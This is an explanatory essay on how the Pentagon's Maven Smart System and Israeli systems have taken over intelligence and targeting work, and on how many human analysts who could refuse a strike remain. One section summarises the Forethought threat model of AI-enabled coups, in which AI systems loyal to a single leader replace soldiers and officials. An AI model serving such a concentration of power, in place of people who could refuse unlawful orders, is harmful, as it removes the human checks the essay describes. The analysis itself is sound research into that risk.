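# AI in military targeting and intelligence analysis, and the people it replaces

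## What analysts do in targeting, and why their number matters

Intelligence analysts turn raw material, such as drone video, intercepted calls and written reports, into findings that others act on. In the military, much of this work supports targeting, the process from finding a possible target to striking it and assessing the damage. This work has traditionally needed large staffs. Militaries have begun to hand parts of it to artificial intelligence, most prominently in the Pentagon's Maven Smart System and in Gospel and Lavender, two Israeli systems that journalists reported were used in the war in Gaza.

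An analyst can notice that a target is wrong or decline to pass it on, so a force that needs fewer analysts has fewer people who can do either.

### An ordinary target

In *Reaper drone and analyst behind RAF's lethal unmanned aerial weapon*, Forces News describes how analysts work when the Royal Air Force flies the Reaper, an armed drone. A sensor operator sitting next to the pilot collects surveillance data and passes it to an imagery analyst. The analyst studies the data, determines a target and sends the result to the people who decide whether to fire.

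In the American drone fleet, the people involved in a strike are farther apart. C4ISRNET's *The hard truth* (2017) describes a US Air Force staff sergeant in Virginia who was the first link in a chain that ran through air operations in Qatar to drone pilots across the United States. She could expect to witness a killing, or take part in a strike, every two to three weeks.

Between those moments, much of the work is watching footage. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *Reaping the rewards* (2015) reported that US drones and other aircraft collected nearly half a million hours of it a year, and an Air Force official confirmed that the service was considering using more contractors to review it. Watching all of it once would take about 250 people working 2,000 hours a year each, not counting the time needed to write reports or check those of colleagues.

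For targets planned in advance, such as buildings, the job is closer to research. The DoD Cyber Exchange's *Joint Targeting Analyst* is an official US job description for the Pentagon's cyber workforce, but it also covers lethal force. Analysts in this role build and maintain an electronic folder on each target and write the damage report after a strike. Senior analysts also present candidate targets to the intelligence agencies for vetting and to the commander for approval. The listed abilities include exercising judgment where policies are not well defined and recognising cognitive biases that may distort the analysis.

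### The steps of targeting

Probasco (2024), in *Building the Tech Coalition*, a study of how a US Army corps developed the Maven system, sets out the working order of a strike. Suppose that an army suspects a warehouse of holding rockets. With damage assessment added at the end, the steps are these:

1. Find. An analyst notices lorries arriving at the warehouse at night and marks it as worth a closer look.
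2. Identify. Analysts compare the video with older images, intercepted calls and informants' reports to establish what the building is and who uses it.
3. Locate. A specialist measures the exact point at which a weapon would have to arrive.
4. Filter to lawful targets. Staff check the building against a no-strike list of protected places, such as hospitals and schools, and test it against the law of war and the force's own rules of engagement.
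5. Prioritise. Staff rank the warehouse against other nominations (a nomination is the proposal of a person, building or object as a target).
6. Assign to a unit. Planners choose who will attack and with what, and estimate the harm to civilians that each weapon would cause.
7. Strike. The unit confirms that the target is still the right one and attacks.
8. Assess damage. Analysts study new images and report whether the attack worked and whether the army should repeat it.

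People make two kinds of decision in this sequence. In review, they check a nominated target's identity, the legality of striking it and the expected civilian harm. In approval, someone with the authority decides that forces may strike.

*Joint Publication 3-60* (2018), the US Joint Chiefs of Staff's doctrine on targeting, allows staff to carry out some of these steps at the same time. Planned targets go through a full cycle of six phases. A target that turns up unexpectedly, usually within the current 24 hours, goes through a compressed sequence: find, fix, track, target, engage, assess. The same general standards apply, but staff may know less about such a target by the time they attack it. An aircraft that carries both sensors and weapons can complete most of the sequence alone, with a much shorter approval process. The number of people involved in a strike therefore varied a great deal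 even before militaries used AI.

### What the software is

Computer vision is software that recognises objects in images. Engineers train it on pictures that people have labelled, until it can mark objects such as vehicles in a satellite photograph. In a targeting staff, it highlights images for analysts to examine, so they do not have to search every frame.

A large language model learns from very large amounts of text to predict what comes next, which lets it summarise, translate and answer questions. It could reduce a month of reports on the warehouse to a page, but that page can read fluently and still contain a mistake, so someone has to check it against the reports.

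Either kind of software may form part of a decision-support system, which finds, ranks or recommends and leaves the formal decision to a person. An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets by itself. Probasco classes the Maven Smart System as decision support. The category depends only on who makes the formal decision, so an officer who studies a folder for an hour and one who presses a button after a few seconds are both receiving decision support.

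### Labour, judgment and refusal

A targeting staff gives its commander labour and judgment, and its members can also refuse, though they do so less willingly. They spend hours watching, typing, measuring and comparing. They use judgment to reach conclusions, for example that the lorries are probably delivering flour. They refuse by declining to do their part on grounds of law or conscience, either openly or by withholding or delaying work.

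Software that watches video replaces analysts' labour, but whether it also replaces their judgment depends on how the army arranges the remaining work. If ten analysts who used to watch screens now check the software's detections against other evidence, their judgment stays in the process and may improve because they are less tired. But if nine of them leave and the tenth accepts detections in bulk, most of that judgment is lost.

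A commander who needs a clerk to type in coordinates depends on that clerk's cooperation, and the clerk can refuse, however simple the task. Automating the typing removes that possibility of refusal, but measures of efficiency will not register the loss because output stays the same or rises. Probasco found that a cell of roughly 20 people using Maven matched the performance of one that had more than 2,000 staff in the Iraq war. That comparison measures labour. It does not show how many of the staff no longer needed had ever been able to judge or stop a particular strike, and many of them probably never saw the evidence for most targets.

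### The argument that rulers need other people

The idea that rulers are restrained by needing many people to carry out their orders is older than AI. Gene Sharp, a theorist of nonviolent resistance, argued that the power of rulers "is not intrinsic to them" and comes from the cooperation of the people and institutions they govern. *The Role of Power in Nonviolent Struggle* (1990) counts skills and knowledge among the sources of that power, alongside legitimacy, money and the means of punishment. Officials can decline to carry out instructions, and soldiers and police can do their jobs half-heartedly without openly mutinying. In Sharp's account, how far they frustrate a ruler depends on how many disobey, how many institutions join them and how much the ruler needs them. Automation can both leave fewer people in post who could disobey and reduce the ruler's need for those who remain.

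An invented example shows why the headcount could matter. Suppose each person who handles an unlawful order has a 1 per cent chance of objecting, independently of the others. The chance of at least one objection is about 18 per cent among 20 people (1 − 0.99²⁰) and about 87 per cent among 200. But real people do not decide independently. They watch one another and fear punishment, and an organisation can quickly replace a single objector. Sharp argued that rulers can deal with unorganised opponents one by one, so he stressed the importance of groups and institutions acting together.

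Hannah Arendt considered what would happen if machines replaced a ruler's human helpers. Her *Reflections on Violence* (1969) cites a forecast that robot soldiers would make human soldiers obsolete "within a very few years". The timing was badly wrong, but she took the possibility seriously. In a passage from "On Violence", quoted in the Hannah Arendt Center's *The Impact of Modern Warfare on Power and Politics* (2013), she argues that even a totalitarian ruler who governs by torture needs the secret police and its informers, and that only robot soldiers could change this. Some of these helpers gather information, and software that sifts intelligence could reduce the need for some of them well before robot soldiers are in use.

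Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar updated the argument in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), published by Forethought, a research institute that studies the consequences of advanced AI. They observe that even dictators need soldiers to apply force, civil servants to run the government and workers to keep the economy going. This reliance spreads power through society. Sufficiently advanced AI could end it by letting a leader replace those people with systems loyal to one person or a small group. People's reluctance to carry out illegal or unethical orders would then no longer stand in the way.

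Davidson also said in an interview, AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, that a leader who needs helpers needs justifications they will accept, so their standards limit what the leader attempts even when nobody refuses anything. If he is right, a count of recorded refusals will understate how much the helpers restrained the leader.

Forethought's argument concerns AI that surpasses the best human experts in fields such as strategy and weapons development, and that can control robots able to replace soldiers completely. Forethought described these capabilities as far beyond those of the systems of April 2025. It also didn't expect military AI to obey a single leader by default, because it foresaw pressure to make such systems follow the law. The argument is about seizing power at home, while a targeting cell is directed at a foreign enemy. It gives a reason to count the people in such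 a cell, but it cannot by itself show that software which marks vehicles in a photograph has removed a restraint on anyone.

### Three views of what the change does

Replacing analysts may remove checks, meaning people who can stop, delay or change a strike because of their place in the process. Analysts handle the evidence early and closely, so they are often the first who could know that a target is a mistake or a pretext. Forethought calls human reluctance to follow unethical or illegal orders a crucial check on power throughout history. It also observed that military AI at the time was designed only to follow instructions, with its human operators answerable for legality, so the software would not object in place of a person who had been removed. Forethought was writing mainly about soldiers and officials, but the point reasonably extends to analysts who know enough about a strike to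 object to it. It is weaker where each analyst sees only a fragment.

A more favourable view is that the software takes over the drudgery and gives analysts more time for analysis, while an officer still has to give approval. Probasco describes the process without Maven as manual, inefficient and open to error at every stage from collecting data to granting permission. With the system, computer vision flags particular images for analysts to review, and the request goes up the chain of command for approval as before. The limits of the older arrangement also support this view. The Joint Chiefs of Staff advise against having intelligence agencies vet every target, because doing so would strain the agencies and divert effort from the riskiest cases. Analysts with more time could vet more targets, but commanders could equally use that time to strike more of them, and army leaders have spoken of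 making a thousand targeting decisions in an hour.

Military doctrine gives analysts little formal authority to stop a strike, so they may never have been much of a check, in which case little has been lost. Under Joint Chiefs of Staff doctrine, vetting by the intelligence agencies is optional, and the agencies' responses "do not restrict a commander's authority to engage a target". Under the U.S. Army's *Army Targeting* (2023), intelligence staff recommend how to produce the effect the commander wants, but a fire support officer makes the final decision together with the operations officer. Analysts who identify a target that meets the criteria pass it to the fires cell, which carries out the attack. Analysts could still influence a commander who depends on them for the folder, by delivering it late, spelling out its doubts, or not delivering it at all. Whether they have ever done so is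 a historical question that can't be answered from doctrine.

Each view could be true of one system and false of another. Someone assessing a particular system therefore has to answer the following questions, in this order, since each answer supplies what the next one needs:

1. Who stood between the order and the strike before the system arrived, and what could each of them stop, delay or change?
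2. Which of their tasks does the machine now perform?
3. How much human working time remains for each target?
4. Do the people who remain really review the nominations, with enough time, information and independence to reject one?
5. Did analysts in the old arrangement ever refuse, and did their refusal change anything?
6. Who else can refuse now, including the engineers and companies that supply the software, and the AI models themselves?

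## Listing the people between an order and a strike before AI

A baseline is a list of the people who took part in a strike before the force adopted the software. Without one, an assessor cannot tell whether a new system replaced someone who might have stopped a strike or someone who carried printouts between terminals. The list should cover one kind of strike, by one force, at one date. For each step, the assessor records the person's role and task, what they saw, and whether they could have stopped the strike.

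People can only object to what they know, so it matters what each of them saw. The analyst who watched lorries arrive at the suspected rocket warehouse might realise that they were delivering flour. The specialist who measured the position of its roof had only an image and a request for coordinates, and would have had no reason to doubt the target.

The people involved in a strike have different degrees of power to stop it. A commander can stop it by withholding approval. A lawyer can advise against it, but the commander can go ahead anyway. The specialist who measures the coordinates has no say in the decision, but a bomb guided to coordinates can't be used without them, so a refusal to measure them delays the strike until a colleague does it.

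The Joint Chiefs of Staff divide the targeting cycle into objectives, target development and prioritisation, capabilities analysis, the commander's decision, mission planning and execution, and assessment. These phases are a reasonable starting point but too broad to be rows in the list. Target development alone includes the analyst who finds the warehouse and the colleagues who work out what it is. The assessor should keep dividing the phases until each row describes one kind of person.

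### Counting staff, roles or approvals

Staff numbers are the easiest to find, but they include people who never handle a target and people who are off duty. Kurle, in *Lawyers provide operational advice to CAOC commanders*, describes a team of four legal advisers at the American air headquarters in the Middle East some years after the invasion of Iraq. At least one was on the operations floor at all times. A staff count would include all four, although only one of them might review a particular strike.

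Counting roles avoids this problem and shows which kinds of knowledge went into a decision. But ten analysts in the same role count as one, although ten are more likely to include somebody who notices a mistake. An army could also cut the ten to one without changing the number of roles.

Counting formal approvals leaves out everyone who could only advise or delay, and it wrongly assumes that every signature reflects a decision. In the 1991 Gulf War, according to *Command in Air War* (Kometer, 2005), changes to the day's air missions required a form signed by one of three senior officers. There were so many changes that staff made the routine ones first and got the signature afterwards. A count of approvals would include those signatures as checks, even though the changes had already been made.

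It is therefore best to list the roles first, then add how many people in each role worked on a single strike and which of them had to approve it.

### The American targeting cell in 2003

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the United States and its allies ran the air war from the Combined Air Operations Center in Saudi Arabia. Its time-critical targeting cell handled targets too urgent for the daily plan. Probasco credited this cell with more than 2,000 staff but gave no source for the number.

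The figure of 2,000 is close to the size of the whole centre and cannot be the size of the cell alone. The U.S. Air Force's *Operation Iraqi Freedom* (2003), a statistical summary of the air campaign, puts the centre at 672 people before the war and 1,966 on 21 March 2003. Government Executive's *Air force assesses impact of Iraq campaign* (2003) reported that the air commander's staff prepared the summary and that he signed off on it on 30 April. Orban's *Time-sensitive targeting adds combat flexibility*, a military press article from the war, describes the cell as a 25-person team. Orban does not say whether that means one shift or all of them, but even two shifts of 25 would be less than 3 per cent of the 1,966.

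Most of the centre's staff had other work. The U.S. Air Force's *CAOC nerve center for air operations* lists missile defence, search and rescue, and support for special forces among the centre's jobs, as well as planning and tracking every coalition flight in the region.

But 25 is too low for a baseline, because the cell could not approve a strike alone. Orban writes that it worked with other planners in the centre before any attack went ahead. Kometer writes that in the Afghan war that began in 2001, the cell had only a chief and four others, and they walked around the centre collecting signatures on a coordination sheet. The lawyer was in another part of the building, and the people who measured coordinates were in a different building. Most strikes also needed permission from US Central Command, headquartered in Florida, and this sometimes took hours.

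Some of the analysts were also outside the centre. Newman, Sokoly and colleagues (2005), in *Time Sensitive/Dynamic Targeting Analysis Techniques and Results*, modelled the process for the Air Force after interviewing veterans of the 2003 cell. In their account, images went first to separate intelligence sites, where analysts picked out possible targets and sent them to the centre. Staff at the centre reviewed each possible target before it could become a nomination. In the model, going from a nomination to attack orders took about 20 minutes on average, with a range of 8 to 29.

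Estimating harm to civilians was a separate job. *Team reduces civilian casualties with exact targeting* (Stutz, 2003) describes staff who calculated how a weapon's blast and fragments would affect the people and buildings around a target. If they predicted a lot of civilian harm, their report automatically went up the chain of command, in some cases as far as the defense secretary.

The table combines these accounts into a baseline for one urgent strike.

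| Role | Task | What the person saw | Could they stop the strike? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analyst at an outside site | Find possible targets in images | The images themselves | Yes, by not passing the target on, unless someone else reported it |
| Member of the targeting cell | Identify the target and propose an aircraft and weapon | Photographs, maps and reports | Could reject or question the nomination |
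| Coordinate specialist | Measure the exact aiming point | Images of the site | Could only delay it |
| Civilian-harm estimator | Predict deaths and damage | The target, its surroundings and the weapon | No, but a high estimate sent the decision to a more senior person |
| Legal adviser | Check the law and the rules of engagement | The case put together by the staff | Could advise against it |
| Commander | Approve or reject | The staff's case and advice | Yes |
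| Aircrew | Find the target and attack | The view from the aircraft | Yes, by not releasing the weapon |

The coordinate specialist's row relies on Kometer's account of the Afghan war, and the legal adviser's row relies on Kurle's later description. The last column is partly inferred from each person's task. Orban and Stutz, who both wrote for the military's own press service, do not mention any strike that the staff called off.

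This baseline also covers only a small part of the air war. The Air Force counted 156 missions against time-sensitive targets, meaning leaders, terrorists and weapons of mass destruction, and 686 against other targets that came up during the day, or about 28 missions a day in total. Nearly four-fifths of the roughly 19,900 aiming points struck were in a different category, in which aircraft flew to an assigned area and attacked what they found there or supported troops on the ground.

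Ritchie's *The RAF's Experience of Command and Control in Operation Telic*, a history of the British part in the campaign, explains that on those missions the aircrew took over work that the centre did for planned targets, including choosing the weapon and applying Britain's targeting directive, which set out what British forces could attack. Many people in the centre would never have examined these targets individually. A baseline for this kind of strike would therefore have fewer rows and put much more weight on the crew and the controllers they spoke to.

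### Israel's target bank

Israel's older procedure was designed for targets that the military did not need to strike immediately. A Washington Post investigation, which the NZ Herald republished, describes the target bank kept by Unit 8200, the Israeli military's signals intelligence unit. The bank held precise locations for people and infrastructure belonging to Hamas and Hezbollah, down to a particular tunnel or floor of an apartment building.

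Analysts had to confirm their findings with at least two independent sources and keep the information up to date. A senior officer and a military lawyer then had to validate each proposed target before it entered the target bank. A former military official said the intelligence directorate took years to build such a bank.

| Role | Task | What the person saw | Could they keep a target out of the bank? |
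|---|---|---|---|
| Analyst | Confirm the finding with two sources and keep it up to date | The underlying intelligence | Yes, by not proposing it |
| Senior officer | Validate the target | Presumably the finished proposal | Yes |
| Military lawyer | Check that it complied with international law | Presumably the finished proposal | Yes, because validation was required |

The rule required two sources of evidence, not two people, so one analyst with an intercepted call and a satellite photograph could satisfy it. The procedure guaranteed at least three people for each target, though more may have worked on it.

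The table also stops when the target enters the bank, and the strike could come much later. By then a family might have moved into the building. The lawyer had judged the target at validation, so spotting the change depended on the analysts who updated the entry and on whoever checked the site before the attack. A full baseline for an Israeli strike would need rows for those final checks and for the commander who ordered the strike.

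Analysts in the unit also had influence that a list of approvals would not show. Former senior officers told the Post that even low-level analysts could go over their bosses' heads and warn top commanders directly. The officers were talking mainly about warnings of enemy attacks, but an analyst with serious doubts about a target could presumably have used the same route. All of this comes from anonymous sources. Some of them were critical of the unit's later move to AI and may have remembered the old system as stricter than it was.

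### Why there were too few analysts

Both militaries collected more material than their analysts could examine. In Israel, intercepted conversations sometimes overwhelmed the staff of Unit 8200. One person told the Post that Hamas members used the Arabic word for watermelon as code for a bomb, and that the software of the time could not tell those conversations from ones about fruit. The staff had to listen to all of these conversations or miss some of the ones about bombs.

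For the United States, the growth of drone video made the problem much worse. The Air Force recorded 3,200 hours of video during the 30 days of the 2003 campaign, equivalent to four or five cameras running all the time. The yearly total that the Bureau of Investigative Journalism reported for American aircraft in 2015 is equivalent to about 57 cameras, although it was not limited to one campaign. According to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington research institute CSIS, some drones in Iraq and Afghanistan filmed around the clock without anyone reviewing the footage.

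Satellites added even more imagery. In 2022 the chief technology officer of Maxar, a satellite imaging company, told CSIS that one analyst would need 85 years to review a single day of the company's images. At that rate, Maxar would need about 31,000 analysts to keep up. No army would try to review every image, since many would be of no military interest. Maxar also worked on Maven, so it had a reason to emphasise the problem. Even so, the estimate shows why hiring more analysts could not have solved it.

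Analysts also spent much of their time on work other than analysis. Drew Cukor, a retired Marine colonel and the founding director of Project Maven, said in March 2026 that 97 per cent of the time went on getting the data together and 3 per cent on analysing it. That would leave about 22 minutes for analysis in a 12-hour shift. Cukor gave the figures in an interview while defending a programme he had built, so they are better read as an impression than a measurement.

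If Cukor was roughly right, 100 analysts did as much analysis as three people could do full time. But all 100 looked at evidence and might have noticed something wrong. An army that automated the gathering and kept only three analysts would get the same hours of analysis but have 97 fewer people who could object.

Trained people were scarce before the growth in video. Ritchie reports that the RAF was short of trained targeting staff in 2003, as it had been in earlier operations, and that the coalition could not analyse intelligence quickly enough for the campaign. Only about 43 per cent of the people in the air operations centre had formal training in how such a centre works. Staff who estimated civilian harm learned on the job because no other training was available. A baseline that lists a role as filled may therefore overstate how well the work was done.

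### How a baseline goes wrong

The most common risk is counting clerks and technicians as checks. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said in 2026 that people used to move detections by hand between eight or nine computer systems. These people belong on the list, as does the clerk who types in coordinates, because they could refuse to work. But someone who copies coordinates usually cannot tell that the building is a school, so the assessor should not count them among the people who reviewed the target.

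Suppose a targeting staff of 100 has 80 people who move data and maintain equipment, and 20 who review the evidence. If software replaces the 80, the staff shrinks by 80 per cent but keeps all its reviewers. If it replaces 15 of the reviewers instead, the staff shrinks by only 15 per cent but loses three-quarters of its reviewers.

The opposite mistake is to leave out people who were not in the room. Britain had 55 staff inside the American-led centre in 2003, but its aircraft also operated under a separate British targeting directive. Before the invasion, the British air commander in the Gulf asked London to relax its limits so that his aircraft could join more of the American strikes. London refused, although it later allowed strikes on Iraqi forces that threatened the coalition's build-up. The officials who refused his request limited what British aircraft could attack, but a count of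 the targeting cell would leave them out.

The choice of date can also change the result. The American cell had five people early in the Afghan war and 25 in the Iraq war, and the centre around it almost tripled as the invasion approached. Someone could make a new system look more efficient by comparing it with the largest of these numbers instead of the smallest.

Finally, an assessor might mistake ordinary planning for rejection. Commands nominated 30,542 aiming points during the Iraq campaign, and 25,240 reached the prioritised target list. Reviewers did not necessarily reject the other 5,302, about one in six. Planners may have removed duplicates or run out of aircraft. In two categories the list had more aiming points than the commands had nominated, so staff must have added some or moved them between categories. A removal is evidence of a check only if there is a record of who made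 it and why.

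## Which tasks the Pentagon's Maven system has taken over

Project Maven began with one task, searching drone video for objects. The Pentagon has since built a platform around it that supports nearly every step from finding a target to assessing the damage. The software does far more of the work in some steps than in others.

### From drone video to a targeting platform

The Pentagon founded the project in April 2017, after Drew Cukor's team won over senior officials with a simple demonstration of a model that a start-up had trained on unclassified drone footage for $120,000. The model put a white dot on the screen whenever a particular object appeared. According to *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026), which draws on a history of the project by the journalist Katrina Manson, the team had its first models working in Somalia before the end of the year, but the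 special operations troops there found them useless and disconnected them. With a contractor's help, they later got some value from the detections. During one raid, an algorithm picked out a person hiding in the bushes whom no one watching the video had seen.

At first, analysts saw Maven's detections in the video software they already used. In 2018 Cukor began working with Palantir, a data-analysis company, and other organisations on a dedicated platform, which became the Maven Smart System (MSS). Google, an early contractor, withdrew after its employees protested. The Army's 18th Airborne Corps started testing MSS for targeting in 2020 and used it in 2022 to find Russian targets for Ukraine, passing on as many as 267 in a day.

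Maven now has two main parts. The first is NGA Maven, a set of computer-vision models run by the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which analyses satellite and aerial imagery for the US government. The second is the Maven Smart System (MSS), the platform where users see the models' detections beside other data and act on them.

NGA Maven became a programme of record, which is a formally approved programme with its own place in the Pentagon's budget, about a year before the agency's director, Whitworth, reported on its progress in *VADM Whitworth Delivers Keynote at 2025 GEOINT Symposium* (2025). According to CSIS, a memo of 9 March 2026 from Steve Feinberg, the deputy defense secretary, ordered the same status for MSS and moved responsibility for it to the Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office.

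The Pentagon has since renamed that office the Super Intelligence Office. In November, *Questions about DOD’s frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* (Vincent, 2026) reported that Pentagon spokespeople would not confirm who was running the MSS programme. The office's website now names only its head and his deputy.

### Following one target through the system

Suppose the army watching the suspected rocket warehouse now uses MSS. A computer-vision model, instead of an analyst, does the first search for lorries and draws a yellow box around each one.

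Finding objects in satellite images is harder than most image recognition. Whitworth told The Cipher Brief that a face at an airport passport gate fills about 80 per cent of the camera's view, while an object of interest fills about 0.02 per cent of a picture taken from space. In an image 10,000 pixels wide and high, that is a patch about 140 pixels across.

The analyst then checks that the box contains a lorry. According to CSIS, analysts are still responsible for validating the labels, and MSS lets them do this quickly. One officer Manson interviewed described agreeing with the algorithm in rapid succession: "Accept. Accept. Accept."

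But analysts could not check every label. Whitworth said in 2025 that there were millions of detections a day and that NGA also used AI to sift through them. Checking one million detections at ten seconds each would occupy about 350 people for an eight-hour shift. A person may still confirm the label on any object that becomes a target, but software increasingly determines which objects people look at.

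A confirmed label identifies the lorries but not what they carry. To find that out, analysts used to consult separate systems for video, radar and intercepted calls. MSS shows data from all of them on one map, and the version at US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, drew on 179 data sources in 2024. The analyst can now see straight away that an intercepted call came from the warehouse, but still has to judge whether the callers were talking about rockets or flour.

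Maven can also suggest a target, such as a warehouse, before any analyst has asked about it. According to Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM* (2026), it generates potential targets by comparing public information with the military's own databases. Intelligence staff used to compile the list of possible targets themselves.

The next step is choosing a weapon. This was the job of weaponeers, specialists who match munitions to targets, and of the planners who assigned aircraft. An algorithm in MSS ranks the available options, and a user picks one. In the Pentagon's public demonstrations, the user compares them by time to strike, distance and fuel. Sandboxx's *Maven AI, which is revolutionizing how the US military engages targets* reports that the tool also considers which munition suits the target.

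The planner could use those criteria to see which aircraft could reach the warehouse soonest, but not whether the blast would reach the flats next door. MSS can display information about nearby civilians, but estimating how many of them a particular bomb would kill is a separate task.

MSS then sends the request up the chain of command electronically, so staff no longer have to walk around a building collecting signatures. Army Times' *This system may allow small Army teams to probe 1,000 targets* describes an early exercise in which it took 743 minutes, more than 12 hours, to pass one target digitally to a Marine missile system. After several years of work, the corps could do it in under a minute. Most of the time saved probably came from connecting the systems, since a commander's decision would rarely take 12 hours.

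Officially, approval remains a human task. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, quotes a March 2026 post by Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command: "Humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot".

After the strike, the user can watch the result on the same screen. Defense One lists damage assessment as one of Maven's three core functions, alongside generating targets and matching munitions to them. In 2024, however, Probasco reported that analysts still examined the damage themselves, while the software sent them the work and stored their findings. The software may do more of the assessment now.

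The table compares these changes with the American baseline for an urgent strike in 2003.

| Role in 2003 | What Maven does now | What a person still does |
|---|---|---|
| Analyst at an outside site | Searches images and marks objects | Checks labels and interprets what they mean |
| Member of the targeting cell | Puts the evidence on one map, suggests targets and ranks weapons | Judges what the target is and chooses an option |
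| Coordinate specialist | Reportedly supplies coordinates | Unclear |
| Civilian-harm estimator | Displays information about civilians | Presumably still makes the estimate |
| Legal adviser | Puts the case on a shared screen, at most | Advises the commander |
| Commander | Delivers the request | Approves or rejects it |
| Aircrew | Delivers the order | Find the target and attack |

Maven may have taken over the work of measuring target coordinates. The system issued precise locations for targets in Iran, according to a Washington Post report summarised by the technology news site The Decoder. It is unclear from the summary whether anyone measured those locations again. If nobody did, the software has replaced a specialist who could once have delayed a strike by refusing to provide coordinates.

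Maven has gone furthest in taking over the work of finding, retrieving and transferring information, which is mostly routine. Suggesting and ranking targets also involves judgment. Analysts used to make the first decision about whether, say, a warehouse deserved a closer look, but if the software suggests the warehouse, they are only responding to its suggestion.

### What language models add

MSS uses large language models through another Palantir product, the Artificial Intelligence Platform. The model has been Anthropic's Claude, but the Pentagon has fallen out with the company and decided to replace Claude. CSIS bases much of its account of the tools on unpublished Palantir documents and Manson's interviews.

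The simplest addition lets users ask questions in plain language. An analyst could ask which warehouses received deliveries at night during the past month, without knowing how to filter the detections by hand.

Sean Batir, who was Maven's chief technology officer at NGA until 2025, told Manson that language models could also find patterns over time in thousands of detections from computer-vision models. For example, a vision model might mark the lorries each night, and a language model might then find that they came only on Tuesdays. Batir said that language models could also help analysts interpret an enemy's intentions and develop possible courses of action. Both tasks used to be central to an intelligence officer's job.

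Before the United States gives an intelligence report to an ally, officials have to check whether policy allows it, which is notoriously slow. MSS also has a portal that tracks requests to share intelligence, searches the policies with a language model and automatically sends out what officials may release. It mostly saves work for administrators, few of whom would have been in a position to question a target.

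Much of the public evidence for these functions comes from Palantir's demonstrations. NDTV describes one in which the software alerts an analyst to unusual enemy activity in radar or satellite imagery, and the analyst questions a chatbot about it. CSIS describes a 2023 demonstration in which the analyst also receives courses of action and starts parts of a plan from the same window. The 2023 demonstration showed features that Palantir was still planning, so it is weak evidence of what soldiers now do.

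Better evidence comes from the war with Iran, which began on 28 February 2026, though the sources are anonymous. The News International's *Anthropic’s AI tool Claude central to US campaign in Iran* (2026) summarises the Washington Post's reporting, in which three people familiar with MSS said it was helping to find and prioritise targets in real time. Two of them said most parts of the military used Claude with Maven every day. According to The Decoder's summary, the system suggested hundreds of targets and ranked them by importance.

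Defense One disputes that Claude itself chose targets. It reports that Claude helps Maven's other models and modules work together and makes the system easier to use, but does not directly recommend targets. Many of those modules existed before language models did.

The two accounts can both be true, because the Post attributed the suggestions to the whole system. Claude might have passed on or explained suggestions that other models produced. Either way, software took over some of the work of proposing targets. It still matters for review which model proposed them, because a vision model is likely to mistake one object for another, while a language model might misread a report or invent a connection between two reports.

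Officials say MSS also processes about 6 million pages of text a day for intelligence and operations (Terrill, 2026, *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide*). Reading that much would take 25,000 people, each reading 240 pages a day. The military never had that many readers, so much of this text would probably have gone unread. Maven has replaced human work in the Marines, who now file situation reports with a Maven application instead of a manual process.

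### How accurate the detections are

In Maven's early days in Somalia, more than half of its detections were wrong, according to Kraus. By 2024 the models had improved, but press reports that year said they correctly identified objects in tests only about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 84 per cent for human analysts working with the 18th Airborne Corps. CSIS writes that by all accounts the system has improved dramatically since then, so these figures are not a reliable guide to its present performance.

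Accuracy also depends heavily on location. *Point, click, destroy*, another review of Manson's book, reports that models' success rate fell from 70 per cent in Afghanistan to 30 per cent in the Philippines, where people walked in front of green jungle instead of dusty ground. Ukrainian snow and Russian tanks with their turrets blown off also caused problems. Engineers can retrain a model for new conditions, but a single algorithm might need 10,000 accurately labelled images.

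More recent official figures measure speed, which can improve without any gain in accuracy. Whitworth said in 2025 that NGA had cut the delay in running its models by 80 per cent in a year, and he told The Cipher Brief that this was the best measure of the year's progress. NGA has also started to accredit models against its own standards, and had accredited two by May 2025. Whitworth did not give their error rates in either account, so outsiders have no current figure.

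Even a model that got only 1% of a million daily detections wrong would produce 10,000 wrong labels a day. An analyst who sees a wrong label can reject it, but a missed object is harder to catch because, without a box on the screen, the analyst has no reason to look there.

Concerns like these help explain why many analysts still search images themselves. In *Sensing the Threat*, Pierson (2026), a former director for analysis at NGA, writes that in January 2026 American intelligence and defence organisations still relied mostly on people to scan images, identify objects and assess changes. Pierson blames institutions more than technology. Secrecy rules often keep developers from getting the images they need to retrain a model. Analysts are personally responsible for their conclusions, so they prefer to check the evidence themselves.

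Targeting also requires finer distinctions than other analysis. An analyst may only need to know that an object is a tank, while someone planning a strike may need to know whether it is a T-72 or a T-90, two Russian models. Images labeled in this much detail are hard to get, and they go out of date when an enemy modifies its equipment.

Pierson wants much faster adoption and so has a reason to emphasise how little has changed. ISS Tracker's *NGA pushes AI adoption as demand grows for always-on intelligence*, however, reported in May 2026 that AI models automated large portions of imagery analysis. Both descriptions could be accurate if the models search most images and analysts then search many of them again. In that case, the software supplements the analysts' work and has replaced less of it than the number of automated detections suggests.

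### Use in the war with Iran

American forces used MSS to help strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war, according to CSIS. Terrill reports that officials credited MSS with helping them identify and bomb more than 2,000 targets within 96 hours. Central Command had hit 5,500 by 11 March (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, later gave a total of 13,000 in 38 days, according to Harper's (2026) report from a September conference, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*.

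These figures give the following rough daily rates. They are only approximate, since officials may have counted targets differently on different occasions.

| Time since the war began | Total targets struck | Average per day since the previous row |
|---|---|---|
| 1 day | More than 1,000 | More than 1,000 |
| 4 days | More than 2,000 | About 330 |
| 12 days | 5,500 | About 440 |
| 38 days | 13,000 | About 290 |

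The first day was exceptional. The average over all 38 days was about 340 targets a day, which fits the range of 300 to 500 that *AI at war* (Pigman, 2026) attributes to CSIS for the period after the first three weeks.

Planners had probably prepared many of the first day's targets before the war, since intelligence staff keep databases of thousands of possible targets. The total for that day therefore shows how quickly American forces could assign and attack targets, but it is much weaker evidence of how quickly Maven could find new ones. As forces worked through the prepared list, they would have depended more on new detections.

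None of the totals separates targets that a model found from those that analysts found and MSS only displayed or passed on. Stanley said that Maven "helped" to strike the 13,000, which could mean either. The Pentagon and Palantir declined to comment to Pigman on how the system had performed. Measuring how much target-finding Maven had taken over would require the origin of each nomination, which the software could presumably record.

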